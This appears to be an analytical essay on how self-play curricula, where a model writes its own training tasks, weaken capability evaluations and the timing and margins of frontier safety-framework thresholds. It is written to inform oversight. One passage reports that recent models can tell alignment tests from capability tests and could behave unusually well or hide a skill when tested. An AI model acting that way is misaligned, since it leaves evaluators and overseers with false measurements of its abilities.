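A developer who can't tell from the tasks what a model is learning has to test the model itself, but a self-chosen curriculum makes those tests less reliable too. In a capability evaluation, a model attempts a set of problems under stated conditions, and evaluators record how many it solves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, runs one of the best-known evaluations. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and skilled people first attempt most of them so that METR knows how long they take a human. The model then attempts every task, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon would solve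 roughly half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

### Skills that nobody wrote a test for

A fixed test suite covers the skills its authors thought of. When people also choose the training tasks, they know which skills to test, but a model that proposes the tasks may spend much of a run on a skill that no test covers. If it wrote thousands of puzzles about recovering data from damaged disks, the model solving them could become very good at data recovery while every score on the suite stayed the same.

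A model's scores in one domain are also a poor guide to its scores in another. METR found that time horizons grow exponentially in other domains too, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Skills can differ widely even within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, working alone, succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models.

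Test suites missed skills long before models wrote their own tasks, because models trained on web text learned many things that nobody had planned to test. Letting models choose their own tasks makes this problem worse in the later stages of training, where people used to pick the tasks. But developers can at least read the recorded tasks to see what the model practised.

### Results that go out of date

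An evaluation measures one checkpoint, and training may continue during the evaluation. METR runs a model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory these runs take around a day, but METR also has to repair broken tasks, check for cheating and choose software that lets the model use tools, so an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. By then, a model still in training could have changed considerably.

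A developer faces the same delay with human-written tasks, but knows which tasks come next and can prepare tests for them. With a self-chosen curriculum, the tasks the model will train on while a checkpoint is being tested don't exist yet when the test begins.

Out-of-date results are a problem mainly for dangers that arise during training, safeguards that take months to build, and systems that keep learning after release. In other cases, a developer can wait until training ends and test the final model for as long as necessary before releasing it.

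### A success rate that stands still

When self-play uses a learnability reward, the success rate from each round can't replace a separate evaluation. The reward keeps the tasks near the limit of the solver's ability, so the success rate can stay the same however much the solver improves.

Suppose the solver's chance of completing a task that takes a person *d* minutes is

*p* = *h*/(*h* + *d*)

where *h* is the solver's time horizon in minutes. If the proposer earns most when the solver succeeds half the time, it will write tasks with *d* equal to *h*. When training doubles the solver's horizon, the proposer doubles the length of its tasks, and the success rate remains 50%:

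| Solver's horizon and length of new tasks | Success on new tasks | Success on 10-minute tasks saved from the start | Success on a fixed test of 40-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 20 minutes | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 40 minutes | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 80 minutes | 50% | 89% | 67% |

The solver's ability doubles three times, but the second column doesn't change. Rearranging the formula gives *h* = *d* × *p*/(1 − *p*), so inferring the solver's ability from its success rate requires knowing how hard the tasks are. Under the Absolute Zero formula, the rate would settle nearer 26% but would be just as uninformative. The rate can also rise when ability barely improves, as it did for the larger R-Zero solver in Dineen and colleagues' work once most of its new problems had become too easy.

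Even a 50% success rate means something different on self-chosen tasks. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A learnability reward would be zero for the first two groups, so nearly all the proposer's tasks would come from the third.

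Researchers measure progress on fixed outside problems, such as the Lean problems used by Bailey and colleagues or the web text and images used by Levine's team. Tasks saved from early rounds are easier to obtain and can substitute for these if the system never trains on them, but they measure progress only on the kinds of tasks the proposer wrote. A solver that got better at the long "or" theorems in Bailey and colleagues' unguided run would have scored well on saved tasks without becoming much better at useful mathematics.

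However, fixed problems eventually become too easy to measure further progress well. In the example above, a solver with a horizon of 640 minutes would score 94% on the 40-minute tasks, and doubling its horizon again would add only three points.

This difficulty comes directly from matching tasks to the learner, unlike gaps in coverage and out-of-date results. Something similar can happen when people choose the tasks, because the overall success rate may not change if researchers give their agents harder work as the agents improve. OpenAI partly avoids this by grouping tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%.

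### What is getting harder for all strong models

Sorting tasks by human time works only while people can still supply suitable tasks and times. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with around every seven months for 2019 to 2025 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, and they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

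These measurements show how quickly a fixed suite can become too easy. METR considered readings above 16 hours unreliable on its previous suite because it had too few tasks of that length to show where a strong model begins to fail. The measurements don't separate models by who wrote their training tasks, so they can't show whether self-choice contributed to the progress.

Another group had this problem when it estimated how well GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, works without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 reached that level on only four. To get even a rough estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on them, so the result depends partly on assumed scores.

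Longer tasks also cost more to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, and timing people on tasks that much longer would cost over $10 million at the same rate. METR has already had to economise. In January 2026 it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. One approach in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the human times could lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, but the correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

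Some tasks are hard to score, whatever their length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and to grade philosophical arguments. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models graded the arguments worse than people did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and warns that it may not extend to other work. Self-play also depends on automatic checks, so the skills it improves fastest are probably those that existing tests measure best. That is mildly reassuring, although training on checkable tasks can also improve other skills.

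Critics argue that time horizons exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where real work is messier and agents manage much shorter tasks. OpenAI's success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours looks modest beside a horizon of 27 hours, and METR itself describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work. But this objection is weaker for some dangerous skills. Breaking into a server, for example, has a clear test of success, much like METR's tasks.

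Strong models may also recognise that they are being tested. A November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes work by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor. They had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises a test could behave unusually well in alignment tests or hide a skill in capability tests, but recognising the test doesn't mean the model will do either.

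In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist describes the company's large training runs as experiments with sometimes surprising results (Pachocki, 2026). Those results become harder to interpret as models become more capable, partly because current training methods improve easily measured skills faster than others. An AI system can become very useful or very dangerous without surpassing people at every skill, and Pachocki writes that as it surpasses them at more skills, it becomes "increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable it is".

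Pachocki doesn't attribute this difficulty to self-chosen tasks. His essay describes people at OpenAI deciding what to train, including a decision to prioritize automating AI research over mathematics research. The essay contains no measurements, but as chief scientist he has far better access to the models than an outside tester and still describes the difficulty, so giving outsiders the same access probably wouldn't remove it.

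### Automated Capability Discovery

A model might be able to produce enough tests when people can't. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, the scientist, write tasks for another, the subject, to find out what the subject could already do. The subject could be a copy of the scientist. These roles resemble proposer and solver, but neither model learns from the results.

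The search starts from an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating the phrase "Hello, world!". Each round has four steps:

1. The scientist sees a random sample of the archive.
2. It writes a new family of tasks as a Python program, with specific examples, instructions and a scoring method. A program scores tasks that have a single right answer, and GPT-4o judges the rest. The scientist then looks for errors, checks how easily the subject solves the tasks, and adjusts their difficulty.
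3. Software finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards the new family unless it seems interestingly different from them.
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure mode if it consistently fails.

Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as both scientist and subject. The system kept 1,330 tasks, which fell into 25 groups, and each task cost about ten cents to create. The tasks showed that GPT-4o could solve a logic riddle with 17 clues, but they also revealed some odd failures. For example, when GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it left out the last step.

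To check these results, the researchers showed people the tasks and GPT-4o's answers. People considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The agreement between the automatic scores and the human ones was 0.86 on a measure called F1, which is

F1 = 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*)

where *a* is the number of answers that both accept, *b* the number that only the automatic judge accepts, and *c* the number that only people accept. With *a* = 82, *b* = 18 and *c* = 9, for example, F1 is 0.86. As in this example, the judge was somewhat lenient. For dangerous skills, a lenient judge is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss something. But agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult, and those are the tasks that matter most for testing a strong model.

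GPT-4o also missed many ways of testing itself. The system kept 27% of proposals over the whole run, and about 20% were still new enough to keep at the end. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it found 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o in 46 groups. These covered many of the same areas as GPT-4o's own tasks and added subjects such as advanced music theory and languages for imaginary species. Lu and colleagues recommend combining several scientists and using the method to supplement existing tests rather than replace them.

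In their experiments, repeated searches with different random seeds produced consistent final collections of tasks. This suggests that a model has stable inclinations about what tasks to write, which would help forecasters. However, the scientist model's weights never changed, so the experiments had no feedback from learning that could magnify an early accident, as feedback does in the Pólya urn.

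The scientist adapts each task to its subject, so the share of tasks solved measures ability no better than a solver's success rate in self-play does. To compare GPT-4o with the smaller Llama3-8B, the researchers gave both models the same 1,330 tasks. Llama3-8B did much worse at multi-step reasoning, but the gap was narrower in creative writing.

The method's main weakness for safety is that every task consisted of one written question and one written answer. Breaking into a server usually takes many steps with software tools, and a model's answer to a single question may be poor evidence of whether it can carry them out. A clear task also isn't necessarily a useful evaluation. The people in the survey judged whether tasks made sense, while METR's staff judged whether the newer models' designs would help with actual research and found none of them useful.

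### Testing more checkpoints

More frequent tests would make results less out of date, but only if the results arrive quickly. Suppose a skill takes *w* training steps to go from absent to reliable, tests begin every *m* steps, and the results arrive *r* steps later. If the tests can detect the skill as soon as it begins to develop, the chance of a warning before it becomes reliable is

(*w* − *r*)/*m*

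with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Yoshiyama and colleagues' solver often made most of its progress on a problem within 10 to 20 steps. For a skill that takes 15 steps:

| Steps between tests | Results after 2 steps | Results after 5 steps | Results after 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | 20% | 0% |
| 20 | 65% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A full evaluation that takes a week or two may belong in the last column, where testing more often doesn't help at all. A developer could run short automatic tests often and run the full evaluation only on checkpoints where a short test shows a change. Training would have to pause during the full evaluation.

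Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A developer who tests 50 skills at each of 100 checkpoints makes 5,000 comparisons. If an alarm sounds whenever a score is two standard deviations above its expected value, chance alone will set off about 114 alarms. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations cuts this to about seven, but the tests will miss smaller improvements.

### Held-out tests for known hazards

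A developer can't list every skill a proposer might practise, but it can list many of the dangerous ones and test for them with held-out problems, which people keep out of training. A held-out test of breaking into servers measures that skill whatever tasks the proposer wrote, even if the model learned it from apparently harmless puzzles. Such tests work well for known hazards but don't cover hazards that nobody has considered.

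To rule out a skill, a developer needs about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the model's success rate under the test conditions is below 1%. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling a task stream. Even then, better instructions or tools might bring out a skill that the tests missed. METR tunes its software on a separate, smaller set of tasks for this reason.

Keeping the problems secret also matters. About 15% of METR's suite is public, and most models have similar horizons with or without those tasks. But Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% when METR left them out, because it had scored high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR considers those scores legitimate, so a large gap between public and private tests doesn't prove that a model had seen the answers.

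Self-play creates another way for tests to leak. A proposer might recreate a public problem from its pre-training data, and the solver would then practise it. Software could compare each new task with the held-out tests and drop close matches before training. It would be safer not to penalise the proposer for these matches, because the penalties would gradually teach it what the tests contain.

### Tests that follow the task stream

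A developer can also use the proposer's tasks to decide what to test next. If puzzles about memory errors take up a growing share of the training weight, the developer can test sooner whether the solver can break into servers. The solver may learn a skill faster than the developer can write good tests for it, so the developer would need tests for many subjects ready in advance.

Some of the tests can come from the proposer's own tasks. The system could set aside one accepted task in twenty and never train on it. Giving these tasks to both the current solver and the starting model would make progress visible again. In the earlier example, the solver has an 80-minute horizon and succeeds at 50% of 80-minute tasks, while the starting model, with its 10-minute horizon, would succeed at only 11%. The developer could also pay people to attempt a sample, to learn how hard the tasks are, which the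 success rate alone can't show. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks of that length would take about 133 hours.

But tests chosen this way are weakest where training improves skills that the tasks don't appear to exercise. The tasks generated by the Absolute Zero Reasoner would have led a developer to test almost only programming, but the model improved more in mathematics. A developer would have to reserve some testing for subjects that look unrelated to what the model has practised.

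## What self-chosen tasks do to safety-framework thresholds

Developers of the strongest models use evaluations to decide when they need better safeguards, and set out the rules for this in safety frameworks. A threshold in such a framework combines a dangerous capability, a test meant to give warning before a model has it, a margin between the warning and the danger, and a response the developer must then make. For example, a developer might consider a model dangerous once it can carry out network break-ins that take an expert 40 hours, and start building safeguards when a model manages 20-hour break-ins. The twofold gap allows for errors in the test, progress before the next test, and the time it takes to build the safeguards.

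The same capabilities are dangerous under a self-chosen curriculum, but a model might reach 20-hour break-ins before anyone planned to test for them, and might then go from 20 hours to 40 faster than the margin allows.

### What sets off an assessment

Three of the main safety frameworks in force in late 2026 are companies' own rules: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Another is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

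| Framework | What sets off an assessment or a safeguard | What it covers before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months since the last report, the release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model poses much greater risks | Models in use inside the company, for two kinds of risk |
| OpenAI | Evidence that a model has reached the High or Critical level | Safeguards during development at the Critical level |
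| Google DeepMind | A first external release or a meaningful jump in capability | Detection throughout a model's life |
| EU code | Trigger points that each company sets, a release, or an update to the model's report | Lighter tests during development and training |

Anthropic's rule for internal models requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but only if the risks concern misalignment or automated research. A model whose only new danger was skill with chemical weapons wouldn't require a report until its release. The rule also applies only to models that Anthropic is using, so it doesn't cover a model still in training.

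Under OpenAI's rules, a model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, while a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In a separate statement on its next models, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. Acting whenever a danger can't be ruled out is well suited to self-chosen curricula, because the developer depends less on having predicted the danger.

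The table's triggers for Google DeepMind come from *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of the version before the current one. The summary also describes alert thresholds, set below the dangerous levels, for tests that the company runs frequently after each main stage of training. Google DeepMind says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold.

Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, explains that the EU code calls for light tests throughout a model's development and a full assessment just before release. Companies can set the trigger points for the light tests by time, computing power or stage of development. The code also asks each company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. A company whose model chose its own training tasks would find this capability forecast harder to justify.

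Anthropic's policy uses forecasts differently. A doubling in the pace of AI progress can trigger its threshold for automated research whether the company has observed the doubling or only expects it. The policy doesn't require forecasts of individual skills, and it doesn't mention models that write or select their own training tasks. All three companies have a category for AI that speeds up AI research, but they define it by what a model can do, regardless of how the model learned to do it. The Absolute Zero method, in which a model sets its own training tasks, worked with models as small as 3 billion weights, which almost certainly couldn't do the work of a research team.

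The required responses have also become less rigid. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

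### Two runs with the same computing power

Suppose a company trains two copies of the same model for three months with equal computing power. Both copies start with a success rate of 20% on each of ten skills. In run A, people choose tasks that cover the skills evenly, and all ten rates rise to 27%. In run B, the proposer writes the tasks, and after some early successes it concentrates on breaking into servers. The success rate at breaking into servers rises to 90% while the other nine rates stay at 20%, so the average is also 27%.

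| Trigger for an assessment | Does it separate the runs? | When it could reveal the break-in skill |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | No | At a preset point, if the tests include break-ins |
| Elapsed time | No | At the next scheduled date, if the tests include break-ins |
| Release | No | Before outsiders use the model, but perhaps after staff do |
| Average test score | No | Perhaps never |
| Score on a break-in test | Yes | Whenever someone runs the test |
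| Share of break-in tasks in the task stream | Yes | While the solver is still practising |

The AI Act also uses a trigger based on computing power. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Both runs would fall on the same side of this threshold.

Something similar has already happened at a whole company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, after an 11-week investigation, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and attributed most of it to AI. A trigger based only on computing power would have missed this acceleration. But METR investigated AI's help with research that people still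 controlled, so its findings aren't evidence about self-chosen tasks.

How the frameworks would treat run B depends largely on the hazard. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity separately, so a break-in test on an early checkpoint could make its Critical rules apply during training. None of Anthropic's four thresholds mentions cyberattacks, but skill at break-ins would be relevant to its threshold for misaligned AI, which concerns a model's ability to carry out sabotage. Under Google DeepMind's trigger, the outcome depends largely on whether a jump in one skill counts as meaningful when the average has risen by seven points. A company following the EU code would catch run B during training only if one of its light tests covered break-ins.

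Developers can reasonably reply that thresholds concern measured ability, whatever training produced it, so a framework doesn't need to mention self-chosen tasks. On a held-out break-in test, run A would score 27% and run B 90%, and the testers wouldn't need to know how either model had practised. Special rules for self-chosen curricula might also be easy to evade, because a company could have someone approve each task with a click and call the curriculum human-chosen.

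The reply works for the definition of a threshold but less well for the timetable and the margin. No company can run every test on every checkpoint, so it uses what it knows about the training to decide what to test and when. It also sets the width of the margin according to how fast it expects the model to improve.

### How wide the margin has to be

If ability doubles every *d* months, and the margin has to cover *t* months of progress, the warning must come when the model's ability is still a factor of

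*M* = 2^(*t*/*d*)

below the dangerous level. METR's latest estimate for time horizons is a doubling every 3.6 months, so with tests every three months ability grows about 1.8-fold from one test to the next. If a run improves twice as fast, ability grows about 3.2-fold.

| Time the margin has to cover | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
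| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 15 |

For the developer worried about 40-hour break-ins, a 1.8-fold margin sets the warning threshold at about 22 hours. A model that scores just under 22 hours triggers no warning. If it then improves twice as fast as expected, it passes 40 hours about seven weeks later and reaches 70 hours by the next test.

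Three months is an optimistic estimate of the time a warning must cover. If waiting for results adds a month and building safeguards adds three, the total is seven months, and the warning has to come at about 10 hours at the expected pace or 2.7 hours at twice that pace. Anthropic's Risk Reports can leave a similar gap. They may appear six months apart and describe the company's models as they were 30 days before publication, so the information in the newest report can be seven months old. Anthropic also publishes analyses between reports, so the gap will often be shorter.

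Doubling the pace squares the required margin, which is why the last column grows so quickly. Anthropic's policy gives a similar example for AI progress as a whole. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by nine, a year at twice the pace is equivalent to multiplying it by 81. A developer who is unsure whether a self-chosen curriculum will double a model's pace is therefore much more uncertain about the margin than about the pace.

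Developers can also misjudge the pace of progress when models don't choose their own tasks. The first column uses the 2019 to 2025 growth rate of time horizons. A developer who planned quarterly tests around that rate would have allowed for 1.3-fold growth per quarter, but the recent figure is 1.8-fold. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

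Anthropic's first policy specified a sixfold buffer, measured in the scale of training, but the company later dropped it. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, because its methods couldn't make such predictions confidently. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. The new policy called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect test results. It also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. A fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) would trigger an assessment sooner.

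Self-chosen curricula make it less safe to assume that a model will improve smoothly. Levine's curves and those of Bailey and colleagues suggest that overall performance may still improve smoothly, but a safety margin for break-ins depends on one skill. If that skill goes from absent to reliable between two tests, as some skills did within 20 training steps in Yoshiyama and colleagues' system, no multiple gives a wide enough margin. The developer would do better to base the warning on parts of the skill, for example when a model can find a flaw in a server and write a program that exploits it, but can't yet move through the rest of the network.

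### How reliable the assessments are

A margin's reliability also depends on the assessment behind it. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

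If a company's case for safety depends mainly on what its models can't do, it has to measure their abilities correctly, and self-chosen tasks make that harder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, among other limitations, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. It also claims that the specific training processes behind Anthropic's models are somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden, pervasive misalignment. A company that used a self-chosen curriculum would have to defend that claim for tasks that no person had chosen.

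METR's misalignment review didn't test how well Anthropic measures every dangerous skill, but Anthropic's threshold for automated research raises similar doubts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

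If the models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, the announcement came almost four months late, which is slightly more than one doubling at METR's rate. Part of the difficulty is defining the threshold. Anthropic revised its wording in April and again in July, and acknowledges in its policy that the threshold has been hard to make precise. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company admits it hasn't always spotted significant acceleration immediately and may fail to do so again. The announcement shows that a company can act on a forecast before any single model passes a test, but Anthropic was forecasting its overall pace, which is easier than forecasting when one skill will appear.

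Outsiders have few ways to check such judgements. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by Frontierrisk, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators in OpenAI's published assessment of GPT-5.5. Even if a company assessed a run with self-chosen tasks well, the public would have to take much of the assessment on trust.

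### Earlier warnings and slower training

The simplest change would be to start an assessment when the task stream shifts. The 30-day period in Anthropic's policy begins when the company determines that an internal model is much riskier than earlier ones, which it can do only after examining the model. The period could instead begin when hazardous tasks pass a preset share of the training weight. With quarterly tests, the average delay between a skill starting to develop at a random time and the next test is six and a half weeks. A weekly check of the task stream would cut that delay to a few days.

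Anthropic's policy describes an "eyes on everything" goal that might make this fairly easy. The company would keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. If the logs include task streams, the same search could count hazardous tasks. But such a trigger would miss skills that a model picks up from unrelated practice, as the Absolute Zero Reasoner did with mathematics, so scheduled tests would have to continue.

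Wider margins don't require anyone to read the tasks, but they bring in safeguards too early if the fast run never comes. The developer in the earlier example would have to set the alarm at 2.7 hours to have seven months before a model reached 40 hours at twice the expected pace. At the expected pace, the model would take 14 months, so the safeguards would be ready about ten months early and would burden users and staff while the model was still far from dangerous. A company under commercial pressure will be tempted to narrow the margin if alarms keep coming this early.

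Developers can also pause between stages of training, because a model doesn't improve while it waits. If a developer divides a three-month run into one-month stages and waits for test results before starting the next stage, the margin for progress between tests needs to cover only one month. Even at twice the expected pace, ability would grow 1.5-fold in a stage, compared with 3.2-fold over three months. With two weeks of testing after each of the first two stages, the run would take about four months instead of three. The processors could do other work during the pauses.

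The developer could also have the proposer write each stage's tasks during the pause before it, so people could inspect them in advance. The tasks would fit the solver less closely by the end of the stage, because the proposer wrote them for a weaker model, but the results of *The Frontier Must Grow* suggest the loss might be small.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the most prominent proposal for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies, and would limit the speed of self-improvement and the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable.

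That wait would give a developer time to evaluate the model fully and to train a fresh copy on the recorded tasks to see what it learns from them. It would also constrain developers at the current pace. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. If each had counted as much stronger than the last, the wait would have been longer than some of the gaps between them.

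However, the wait applies between models, while a self-chosen curriculum improves the proposer within a single run. If each of the Absolute Zero Reasoner's 500 rounds counted as a new model, waits of 60 days would add up to 82 years. But the proposer could improve throughout the run without triggering a wait if only finished models counted. A workable version might require a wait whenever a checkpoint is much stronger than the last one the company fully tested, even mid-run. To catch run B, the company would have to compare checkpoints skill by skill, because the average rose by only seven points.

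The embedded evaluators in Amodei's outline could help with that judgement. They would have access similar to an employee's, so they could in principle read the task stream during a run and ask for a test when the tasks shifted. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators. Their access would matter most for hazards that a company has little reason to look for, but the public would benefit only if the evaluators could publish their conclusions without the kind of redactions that METR had to accept.
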